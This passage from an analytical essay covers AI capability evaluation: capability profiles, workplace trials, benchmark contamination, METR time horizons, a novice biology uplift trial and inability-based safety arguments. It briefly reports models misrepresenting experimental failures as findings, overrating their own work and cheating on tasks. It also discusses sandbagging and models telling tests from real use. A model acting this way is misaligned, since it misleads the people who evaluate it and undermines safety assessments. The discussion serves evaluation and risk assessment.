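| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The six profiles had similar shapes, with knowledge and language near the top and reasoning about objects near the bottom. Planning was weak on average, but not for all six systems, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 while the next best system reached 2.37. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning are better candidates for a shared weakness, since they were among the weakest capabilities of even the best systems.

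The estimates depend heavily on the formula, though. Accuracy on items that need language was only two points higher than on items that need instrumental reasoning, but the estimated levels differ by almost three. Nearly every item needs both, so the estimates depend on how the formula divides the failures between them. The estimates for the weakest capabilities were also strongly correlated with others, which suggests that the data could not fully separate them. Because α also affects the results, the levels are more reliable as a guide to relative strengths than as points on the 0-to-5 scale.

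### What the workplace study found about suitability

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they chose five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The team calculated each system's suitability as an average of its capability levels, weighted by the average points.

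Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order hardly changed between activities because employees gave similar answers for most of them, favouring planning, memory and language. When the team combined suitability with the importance of each activity, research, administration and data analysis were the best candidates for AI. At one company, which supplied 35 responses, problem solving and computer use were important but poorly suited to most of the systems.

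These scores aren't chances of success, because the survey asked how important each capability was, not how much of it the work demanded. Language is essential both for greeting a customer and for drafting a contract, but the contract demands far more of it. The average also lets strength in one capability make up for weakness in another. If an activity gives planning a weight of 0.6 and language 0.4, a system at level 2 for planning and 4 for language scores 2.8, and so does a system at 4 for planning and 1 for language. If the activity requires at least level 3 in both, neither system is capable enough.

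Employees also rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because people keep track of hidden objects without noticing. The systems' weakest capability therefore had little effect on their suitability scores. A company could get a high score for a job that depends on the one thing all the systems do badly. Prunty and colleagues sensibly recommend using the scores only to choose what to pilot.

### Weaknesses of the demand ratings

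A fixed list of scales can include an ability that every model lacks only if someone thought to add it. The first version of ADeLe was for language models, and the ADeLe Team presents images and robots as possible extensions. A map based on that version would have left out many of the visual failures in ActiveVision. The team also acknowledges that version 1.0 dates from March 2025 and that much stronger models have appeared since.

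The ratings come from language models, which may misjudge what an item demands. Zhou and colleagues report that their rater agreed well with people. In the workplace study, the rank correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 across the 16 capabilities that the team kept. For each of these capabilities, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items, but that is easy to achieve when most items are at similar levels. On the final scale for language, 97% of items were at level 1 or 2, and two raters choosing between those levels at random would always be within one level of each other.

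Human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, as the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest. Prunty and colleagues based their scales on human ability, so that most adults could meet level 1 and only a small minority could meet level 5. A rater might therefore give ActiveVision's rope puzzles a low level, and the map would wrongly predict that a strong model could solve them. Evaluators can check for this error by looking for low-rated items that models fail. If there are many, the list probably needs a new scale.

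### Building the shared frontier

Once several models have profiles on the same scales, an evaluator can build the shared frontier by taking the highest level on each capability. Eureka's chart did something similar with the best score on each test. Here is an invented example with three models:

| | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Capability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
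| Model C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared frontier | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Models A and B have the same average level, so a single-number index might rank them as equals even though they are good at different things.

Assume for now that a model can do a task only if it meets every demand. A task that demands (4, 4, 3) lies exactly on the frontier, but no single model can do it. Model A falls short on capability 2, model B on capabilities 1 and 3, and model C on capabilities 1 and 2. Even a perfect selector would fail, because it can only choose one of the three. Models A and B might succeed together if the work can be split, with B doing the part that needs capability 2 and A doing the rest. If one step needs all three capabilities at once, splitting the work won't help.

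A task that demands level 4 on capability 3 is beyond all three models, even if it demands nothing else, and dividing the work among them will not help. Someone would have to improve a model, add a tool or give that part to a person.

Tasks of the first kind are easy to overlook. With whole-number levels starting at zero, 100 different demand profiles lie on or inside this frontier (5 × 5 × 4). Of these, 87 are within reach of at least one model. The other 13 appear to be covered by the frontier, but no single model can do them. Adding a fourth model with levels (4, 4, 2) would leave the frontier unchanged but reduce the number of profiles that no model can do from 13 to 7. An evaluator should therefore publish each model's profile along with the frontier.

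### What the map needs before it can guide deployment

The models need to be tested with the same setup. If one model had tools and another did not, the highest level on each capability could reflect the tools more than the model. Prunty and colleagues tested models without added software, but point out that such software can supply what a model lacks, for example by keeping a record of things that are out of sight. A company that plans to use such software needs a profile of the model and software together.

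The map also has to show uncertainty, partly because taking the highest of several estimates favours lucky ones, as with the perfect selector. Suppose six models are all truly at level 3, and each estimate is typically off by 0.4, similar to the uncertainty for several capabilities in the workplace study. The highest estimate will average about 3.5, which puts the frontier half a level too high. Retesting the leading model on new items would reduce this error.

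Even with perfectly measured levels, a system that exactly matches an item's demands has only a 50% chance of success under the workplace study's formula if α is zero. A 95% chance would require a margin of almost three levels on every capability. The team assumed the steepness of this curve, so the true margin could be much smaller or larger. Still, a model can do a task on the frontier only some of the time, so a user who needs consistent success is better off with tasks well inside it.

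An evaluator can locate the limit of a model's ability only with items both easier and harder than that limit. In the workplace study, no item reached level 5 on any capability, and few reached level 4. If a model passes everything up to level 4, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. The map therefore needs items too hard for current models to solve, and these need the same checks as any other set of items that every model fails.

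Finally, the map needs regular updates. Fixed scales make this easier, because an evaluator can run a new model on the existing items without recalculating the other models' profiles. Zhou and colleagues also offer a smaller set of items that gave consistent results, which would lower the cost of testing. A job's demands change more slowly than the models do, so a company could keep its task ratings for longer, provided it rates demand and not just importance. It would then have to compare the map's predictions with what happens when models do the work. Prunty and colleagues have not yet done this, and they expect it to reveal cases where a machine does a job differently from a person and needs different abilities.

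## What trials on real work show about useful deployment

A capability profile predicts what work a model can do. In a work trial, evaluators test that prediction directly by giving the model a piece of the work and grading the result as they would an employee's. In the 2026 trials, the best models did much of what each task required, but a manager often could not have accepted the result without changes.

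A work trial is closer to everyday use than a test of one ability, so a company that wants the same work done can apply the result with less guesswork. But a failure is harder to trace to a cause. When a model miscounts loops in an ActiveVision picture, there are few possible causes. The cause was less clear when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic. They gave it many examples of their house style, but it produced a chart cluttered with too much information. The model may have misread the examples, which better vision would fix, or it may have seen them well enough but not known what to leave out.

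### How small errors add up

Real jobs also have more steps than test questions. If a job has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, then

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ.

A model that is 98% reliable per step will finish a 20-step job 67% of the time, assuming that its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
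|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

To finish the 20-step job 95% of the time, the model would have to cut its error rate per step from 2% to about 0.26%, nearly an eightfold reduction.

Catching mistakes can have the same effect. If the model catches and fixes a share r of its errors, its success rate per step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). At 98% per step, fixing half of the errors raises the chance of finishing 20 steps from 67% to 82%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 96%. A model's ability to judge its own work therefore matters a great deal on long jobs, and several trials found that ability weak.

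### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and designing research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

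Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for a person. But Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For instance, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

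GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Evaluators make the same mistake when they treat failures caused by a faulty test as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Hong repeated the trial in November with newer models, and Epoch staff again graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of test scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

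In the research tasks, models repeatedly stuck with their first attempt, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults look like shared weaknesses, but average scores don't measure how much the models' failures overlapped. Since the best model met 82% of the requirements, at most about 18% were missed by all six.

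No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. In October, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do is a form of adversarial filtering, so the trial cannot show what share of Epoch's work models still cannot do. It is better evidence about the remaining tasks, though it comes from one small research organisation and, in the October round at least, from single attempts.

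The trial also gave the models no feedback, though a new employee whose chart is too cluttered will usually do better after some. Until recently, models improved little with practice. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. If they can learn office work the same way, trials without feedback will understate how useful they become after a few weeks.

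### Judging and producing research

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' research judgment by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

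The newer models' lower scores don't show that their judgment is worse. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so even the best result in August was barely distinguishable from guessing. A later score near 50% could reflect the same ability with slightly worse luck. The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger, because the human score of 77% lies outside that interval. The results also show no sign that progress on mathematics and programming has carried over to this kind of judgment.

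Models have also had trouble producing new research methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?: Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, even though the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These results are early and use only one published technique for comparison. If that technique is unusually good, any researcher would look poor beside it.

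*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with similar results. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies, mostly about small language models. They reliably checked work when they could run the code but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Models can find their own mistakes in some settings, particularly when running a program can reveal them.

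That may also be why models can help prove mathematical theorems yet struggle to plan a useful pilot study. Researchers can check a proof with Lean, but they have no program for judging whether an experiment is worth running.

### From clumsy mistakes to missed context

As models improve, their mistakes on office work seem to become less obvious. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer support agents at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The models had to search records of customers, orders and support requests to complete 150 tasks. The best, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. The team, from the data company Surge AI, read the failed attempts and sorted the causes into five levels:

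1. *Tool use.* Asked to find customers with gold or platinum status, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro typed "gold" into the field for a customer's ID number.
2. *Planning.* To find who had bought a recalled part, a model had to look up the part's ID and then search the orders. Two weaker models skipped the first step and entered the part's name where the ID belonged.
3. *Adaptability.* A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models found nothing and reported that the shop didn't sell the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the empty result was odd and searched another way.
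4. *Groundedness*, or keeping to the facts at hand. The instructions gave the date as September 2025, but Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024 and then presented them as orders from 2025.
5. *Common sense.* GPT-5 had to find requests that belonged under "returns". It overlooked a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, which meant there was something to send back.

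Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, and stronger ones mostly at the last two. Part of this pattern comes from the order of the work. A model that can't search the records never gets far enough to misunderstand them, so its failure counts as poor tool use even if its common sense is worse. Ritchie and colleagues described the pattern without counting how many failures occurred at each level, which they left for future work.

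Some failures at the top level are debatable. One customer wrote, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account. Ritchie and colleagues think a person would immediately see that the customer was only identifying herself. That is the more likely meaning, but a careful employee might have asked her what she meant.

None of these models is a frontier model today, but a later test found much the same shift. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from four multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that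 required combining several sources. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of all the tasks.

With this change, users get better work, but the remaining errors are harder to spot. Anyone can see that a search for a customer called "gold" has gone wrong, but a reviewer will only notice that a polished strategy memo overlooks a figure in another file if they know about that file.

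### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept a model's work. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People compare each result with a paid professional's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

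The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 followed with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

Better models account for only part of this rise, because the harness also improved. The newer models could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed each result and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit, because it costs more to run.

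Models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. This conflicts with the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which each extra hour of human work adds chances to fail, so models do worse on longer projects. Current models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Working time is a poor measure of how many difficult steps a model faces. Someone deciding what to delegate should look at what the job requires, and not assume that short jobs are safe.

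The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an agent that opened the files and inspected the work. The Center set the agent's strictness to match people's overall verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about two to three times as many as people did, though it still ranked the models almost correctly.

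One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and did not match the picture. To notice this, a grader has to open and examine the 3D file, which requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. Like a second model used as a checker, the grader tends to miss the mistakes the worker makes.

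### GDPval and the effect of new tasks

Models appear much closer to professional standards on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. But Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, found that scores fell sharply when it added tasks the models could not have seen.

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference (points) |
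|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the extended version. Developers may have trained some models on the public tasks or on close imitations of them, which would raise those scores without improving the models' work on new tasks as much. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that alone would not explain why Fable 5's score fell so much less than the others'. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, so an independent set of new tasks would be useful. Until one exists, a company should put little weight on small differences in GDPval scores and try the models on its own unpublished work.

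### Which work activities are weak

Scores for whole occupations are too broad to show which parts of a job to keep for people. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) linked models' results to smaller work activities. They took 615 questions from business school teaching cases, turned the instructors' solutions into checklists, and had a language model grade the answers. They then matched each question to an activity in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what jobs involve.

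GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 82% to 88% with partial credit. At least one of the three scored above 70% on all but 43 questions (7.0%). Models scored lowest on identifying business opportunities (71% on average), advising on financial matters (77%) and preparing financial documents (78%). They scored close to 100% on explaining financial information and on analysing data mathematically.

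Patel and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that open-ended advice is among the hardest kinds of work for these models. Their result for business opportunities comes from four questions, and their result for financial advice comes from six. Models averaged 88% on the 88 questions that involved advising on business or operations, which is above their overall level. The subject and type of a question together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, while the particular case study explained 22%. A manager would therefore learn more from trying a model on a few real files than from looking up the activity in the catalogue.

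The strict scores are more useful for deciding how much review the work needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every checklist item for only 49.6% of questions, and the larger and newer Claude Fable 5 did so for 50.9%. The checklists average nearly 14 items. If Sonnet had an independent 88.4% chance of meeting each one, it would give a complete answer about 19% of the time. It gave complete answers much more often than that because its omissions were concentrated in certain questions. This kind of clustering, which also appeared in Humanity's First Exam, makes the compounding formula's estimate too low here.

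An instructor's checklist is also an imperfect standard. A student could leave out one item and still deserve a high mark, so some incomplete answers would be good enough for a client. But false statements about anything outside the checklist lose no marks, so an answer could get full marks and still mislead someone.

### Why one model can score 3% or 88%

Several of these trials tested Claude Fable 5, so we can compare them without changing the model.

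| Trial | What the score counts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks fully solved | 3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| Business cases, strict grading | Answers that meet every requirement | 50.9% |
| GDPval with Mercor's new tasks | Mercor's overall score | 65.3% |
| Business cases, partial credit | Average share of requirements met | 88.0% |

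The two business-case rows use the same questions, so the 37-point gap between them comes from the grading rule alone. The trials also differed in harness and amount of computing, but much of the remaining spread in results probably comes from the work itself. A business case supplies the facts in one document, whereas AA-Briefcase spreads them over thousands of files. Many freelance projects also require specialist software.

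Scores on long office tasks lie between these extremes. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had agents carry out workflows across several business systems, such as staff records and customer service, and checked whether the databases ended up correct. Fable 5 scored highest, at 51%. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. On multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, the best model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5%.

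The choice of model matters in ORGWorld, where the best one completed over three times as many days as most of the others. Some other tests are hard for all of them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields that its makers consider especially valuable, including chip design, law and biology, and reported a best score of 12% in early November.

### Can people supply the missing part?

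These trials mostly test whether a model can do a job alone, but a company can also let the model do most of it and have a person do the rest. Google DeepMind's experience with programming shows that models can be useful long before they can work unaided. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

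The 88% figure is weak evidence of what the models can't do, because it counts a programmer who gives one instruction the same as one who rewrites half the code. Some of the programmers' involvement may also come from company rules or habit. Usage records can't show whether the model would have succeeded alone, which a work trial can test.

Whether this division of labour saves time depends on the cost of checking and repair. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, checking the model's version takes C hours, and the model's work is acceptable with probability p. If the person has to start again after every failure, using the model saves time only when

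C < pH.

At Fable 5's freelance success rate of 15.8%, a client with a ten-hour project would have to check the result in about an hour and a half. If the person can instead repair a failed draft in a fraction f of the original time, the condition becomes

C < H[1 − f(1 − p)].

If repairs take a fifth of the original time, checking could take more than eight hours and the client would still benefit. A model with a low success rate can therefore still be useful if its failures are easy to fix. This calculation leaves out both the time needed to write instructions and the model's fees, which The Decoder put at over $31 per AA-Briefcase task for Fable 5.

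Some failures are much easier to repair than others. An analyst can add a missing point to a business case in a few minutes, but if a model designs an experiment badly, as GPT-6 Astra did, someone has to run the experiment again. Reviewers can also miss failures. If half of a model's answers are incomplete and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 10% of all answers will still go out incomplete.

By this measure, models' poor judgment of their own work probably limits their usefulness most. It adds to the work of checking in almost every kind of job, and it has shown up in Epoch's trial, the freelance projects, and Owen and Bye's research test. Missed context adds nearly as much work, because the reviewer has to know what the model overlooked. Finding that context is also hard to hand over to a person as a separate step, since the relevant detail could be in any file.

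The visual failures are more severe but easier to work around. A company can have a person count the boxes in a photograph and let the model do the rest of the stock report. If the work is mainly looking at images, though, this would leave little for the model to do.

People can supply the missing part with the least effort when a program does much of the checking, which helps explain why software development has changed so quickly. Epoch's chart-making task also suits this approach, since a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable. Research planning and strategy are much less suited, because judging the result can take nearly as much expertise as producing it. Many jobs also include work that none of these trials cover. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes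 that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

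## What universal failures mean for safe deployment

A failure shared by every current model is a hazard when people rely on the missing ability, but it can be a safeguard when that ability would help someone cause serious harm. For example, a model with weak vision may misjudge whether the cells in a photograph look healthy. That error may spoil a technician's experiment, but it may also hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon.

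A user needs to know how often one chosen model fails. An assessor worried about misuse has to look at the best result from any available model, because someone with harmful aims can switch models, try many times and split the work between models. A failure that only one model has is therefore little protection. Test errors also affect the user and the assessor differently. If a broken task makes every model look incapable, a company may miss a chance to save some work, but a safety assessor may approve a dangerous model.

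### The argument from inability

Developers often defend a release by arguing that the model can't do something that a serious harm would require. The argument has four steps:

1. Name a harm, such as an untrained person producing a dangerous virus.
2. Name an ability that the harm requires and the person lacks, such as practical laboratory skill.
3. Show that the model can't supply this ability, even after a serious effort to get its best performance.
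4. Infer that the model is unlikely to lead to the harm.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls such tests *bottleneck assessments*. They can support releasing a model if they show that the bottleneck would remain even after many people had the model.

The first step covers only harms that somebody has thought of. A model that lacks every ability on an assessor's list could still do damage in a way the list doesn't cover.

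The second step fails if there is a way around the missing ability. A company can have a person count the boxes that a model miscounts, and an attacker can do the same. Experts may also be wrong about which abilities are scarce. In a *threat simulation*, which relies less on their guesses, evaluators ask novices to carry out a harmless version of a long sequence of steps, give a model to only some of them, and compare how many in each group succeed.

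The third step requires good *elicitation*, which means getting a model's best performance through better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Claude Fable 5 did far better on ActiveVision once it could write and run programs, so an assessor who tested it without tools would have badly underestimated it. A low score can also come from a refusal or from *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

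Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth depends on how many people try. Suppose every route to a harm needs one ability, people can get it only from the model, and each attempt to get it succeeds with probability q. The chance of harm from one attempt is at most q, so N attempts lead to at most Nq harms on average. Even 299 independent failures in a row show only that q is below 1%, with 95% confidence, which still allows an average of up to ten successes in 1,000 attempts. The other steps of a harmful plan would make the number of harms lower, but a test of ordinary size can't by itself rule out a rare disaster.

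### Running out of tests that models fail

An evaluator can put an upper limit on an ability only by using tasks that the model fails, and such tasks are becoming scarce. The best-documented example is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

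1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

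If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A short horizon can support an argument from inability. If an attack on a computer network would take experts months of connected work, a model with a two-hour horizon is very unlikely to complete it alone. But models can sometimes complete tasks longer than their horizon. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon will succeed on 17% of attempts at a 60-hour task. Ten independent attempts would give it an 84% chance of at least one success, but real attempts aren't independent, so the gain from repetition is smaller. For example, on tasks close to its own horizon,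 GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt.

METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026 and put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% upper bound of about 60 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the full interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the interval was so wide because the test was nearly saturated, meaning the model failed too few tasks for METR to tell where its ability ended. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

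An upper bound five times the estimate is of little use to an assessor. A plan that would take an expert a full week might be well beyond the model's ability or well within it. Anthropic had a similar problem when it assessed Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. The model did so well on the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had reached the next risk threshold. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who judged that the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They knew the work well, but outsiders may reasonably hesitate to accept a developer's survey of its own staff.

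METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months of progress.

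The trend is more certain than any single horizon. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Increasing the human time by the same multiple also isn't always equally hard for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

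Longer tasks are expensive, and they restore an upper limit only until models solve them. Timing two experts on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work. At the current rate, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold if the project took a year.

METR's judgment tasks may stay useful for longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgment is a real obstacle for a model acting alone on a long, harmful project, but it protects less against a capable person who makes the decisions and delegates the rest to a model.

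### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can also test the whole argument by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

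The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation for poor results.

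Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three quarters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

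Other results suggest that models may help modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and those with models finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, more people with models than without reached the stage. After the trial, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

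The trial also gives reason for caution about the second step of the argument from inability. The team had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn the practical skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A bottleneck may therefore be weaker than experts think, regardless of what the model can do.

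These results apply only to models from mid-2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the trial ended. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may do this less. Users may also have become better at getting help from them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues write that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because someone could combine a model with specialised tools. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. While models improve at the present rate, the results of any trial this slow will be out of date when they appear.

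Bengio and colleagues report that several developers had taken a more cautious position in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The trial doesn't contradict them, because it measured the average benefit to a group of beginners, while the developers were asking whether a dangerous level of help was possible.

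### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now relies on a model's inability to do harm as a safety argument only for the higher of its two biology thresholds. The lower threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) says that Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it, so safety for known weapons depends on stopping people from misusing the model. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

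Mowshowitz agreed with this judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. The doubt is reasonable because steady gains in several abilities can produce a sudden gain on tasks that need all of them. Suppose a project needs five abilities and a model gets each part right 50% of the time. It will complete the project in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵). If each part improves to 90%, it will succeed in about 59% (0.9⁵). An evaluator who tests only the whole project will see low scores for much of that improvement.

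Testing the parts separately gives earlier warning if evaluators know what the parts are. It won't help if the jump comes from a new harness or tool that appears after the assessment. A developer that reassesses only once a year could miss a change as large as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. It would be safer to treat each failure as temporary and prepare safeguards while the model still fails.

### Ability and disposition

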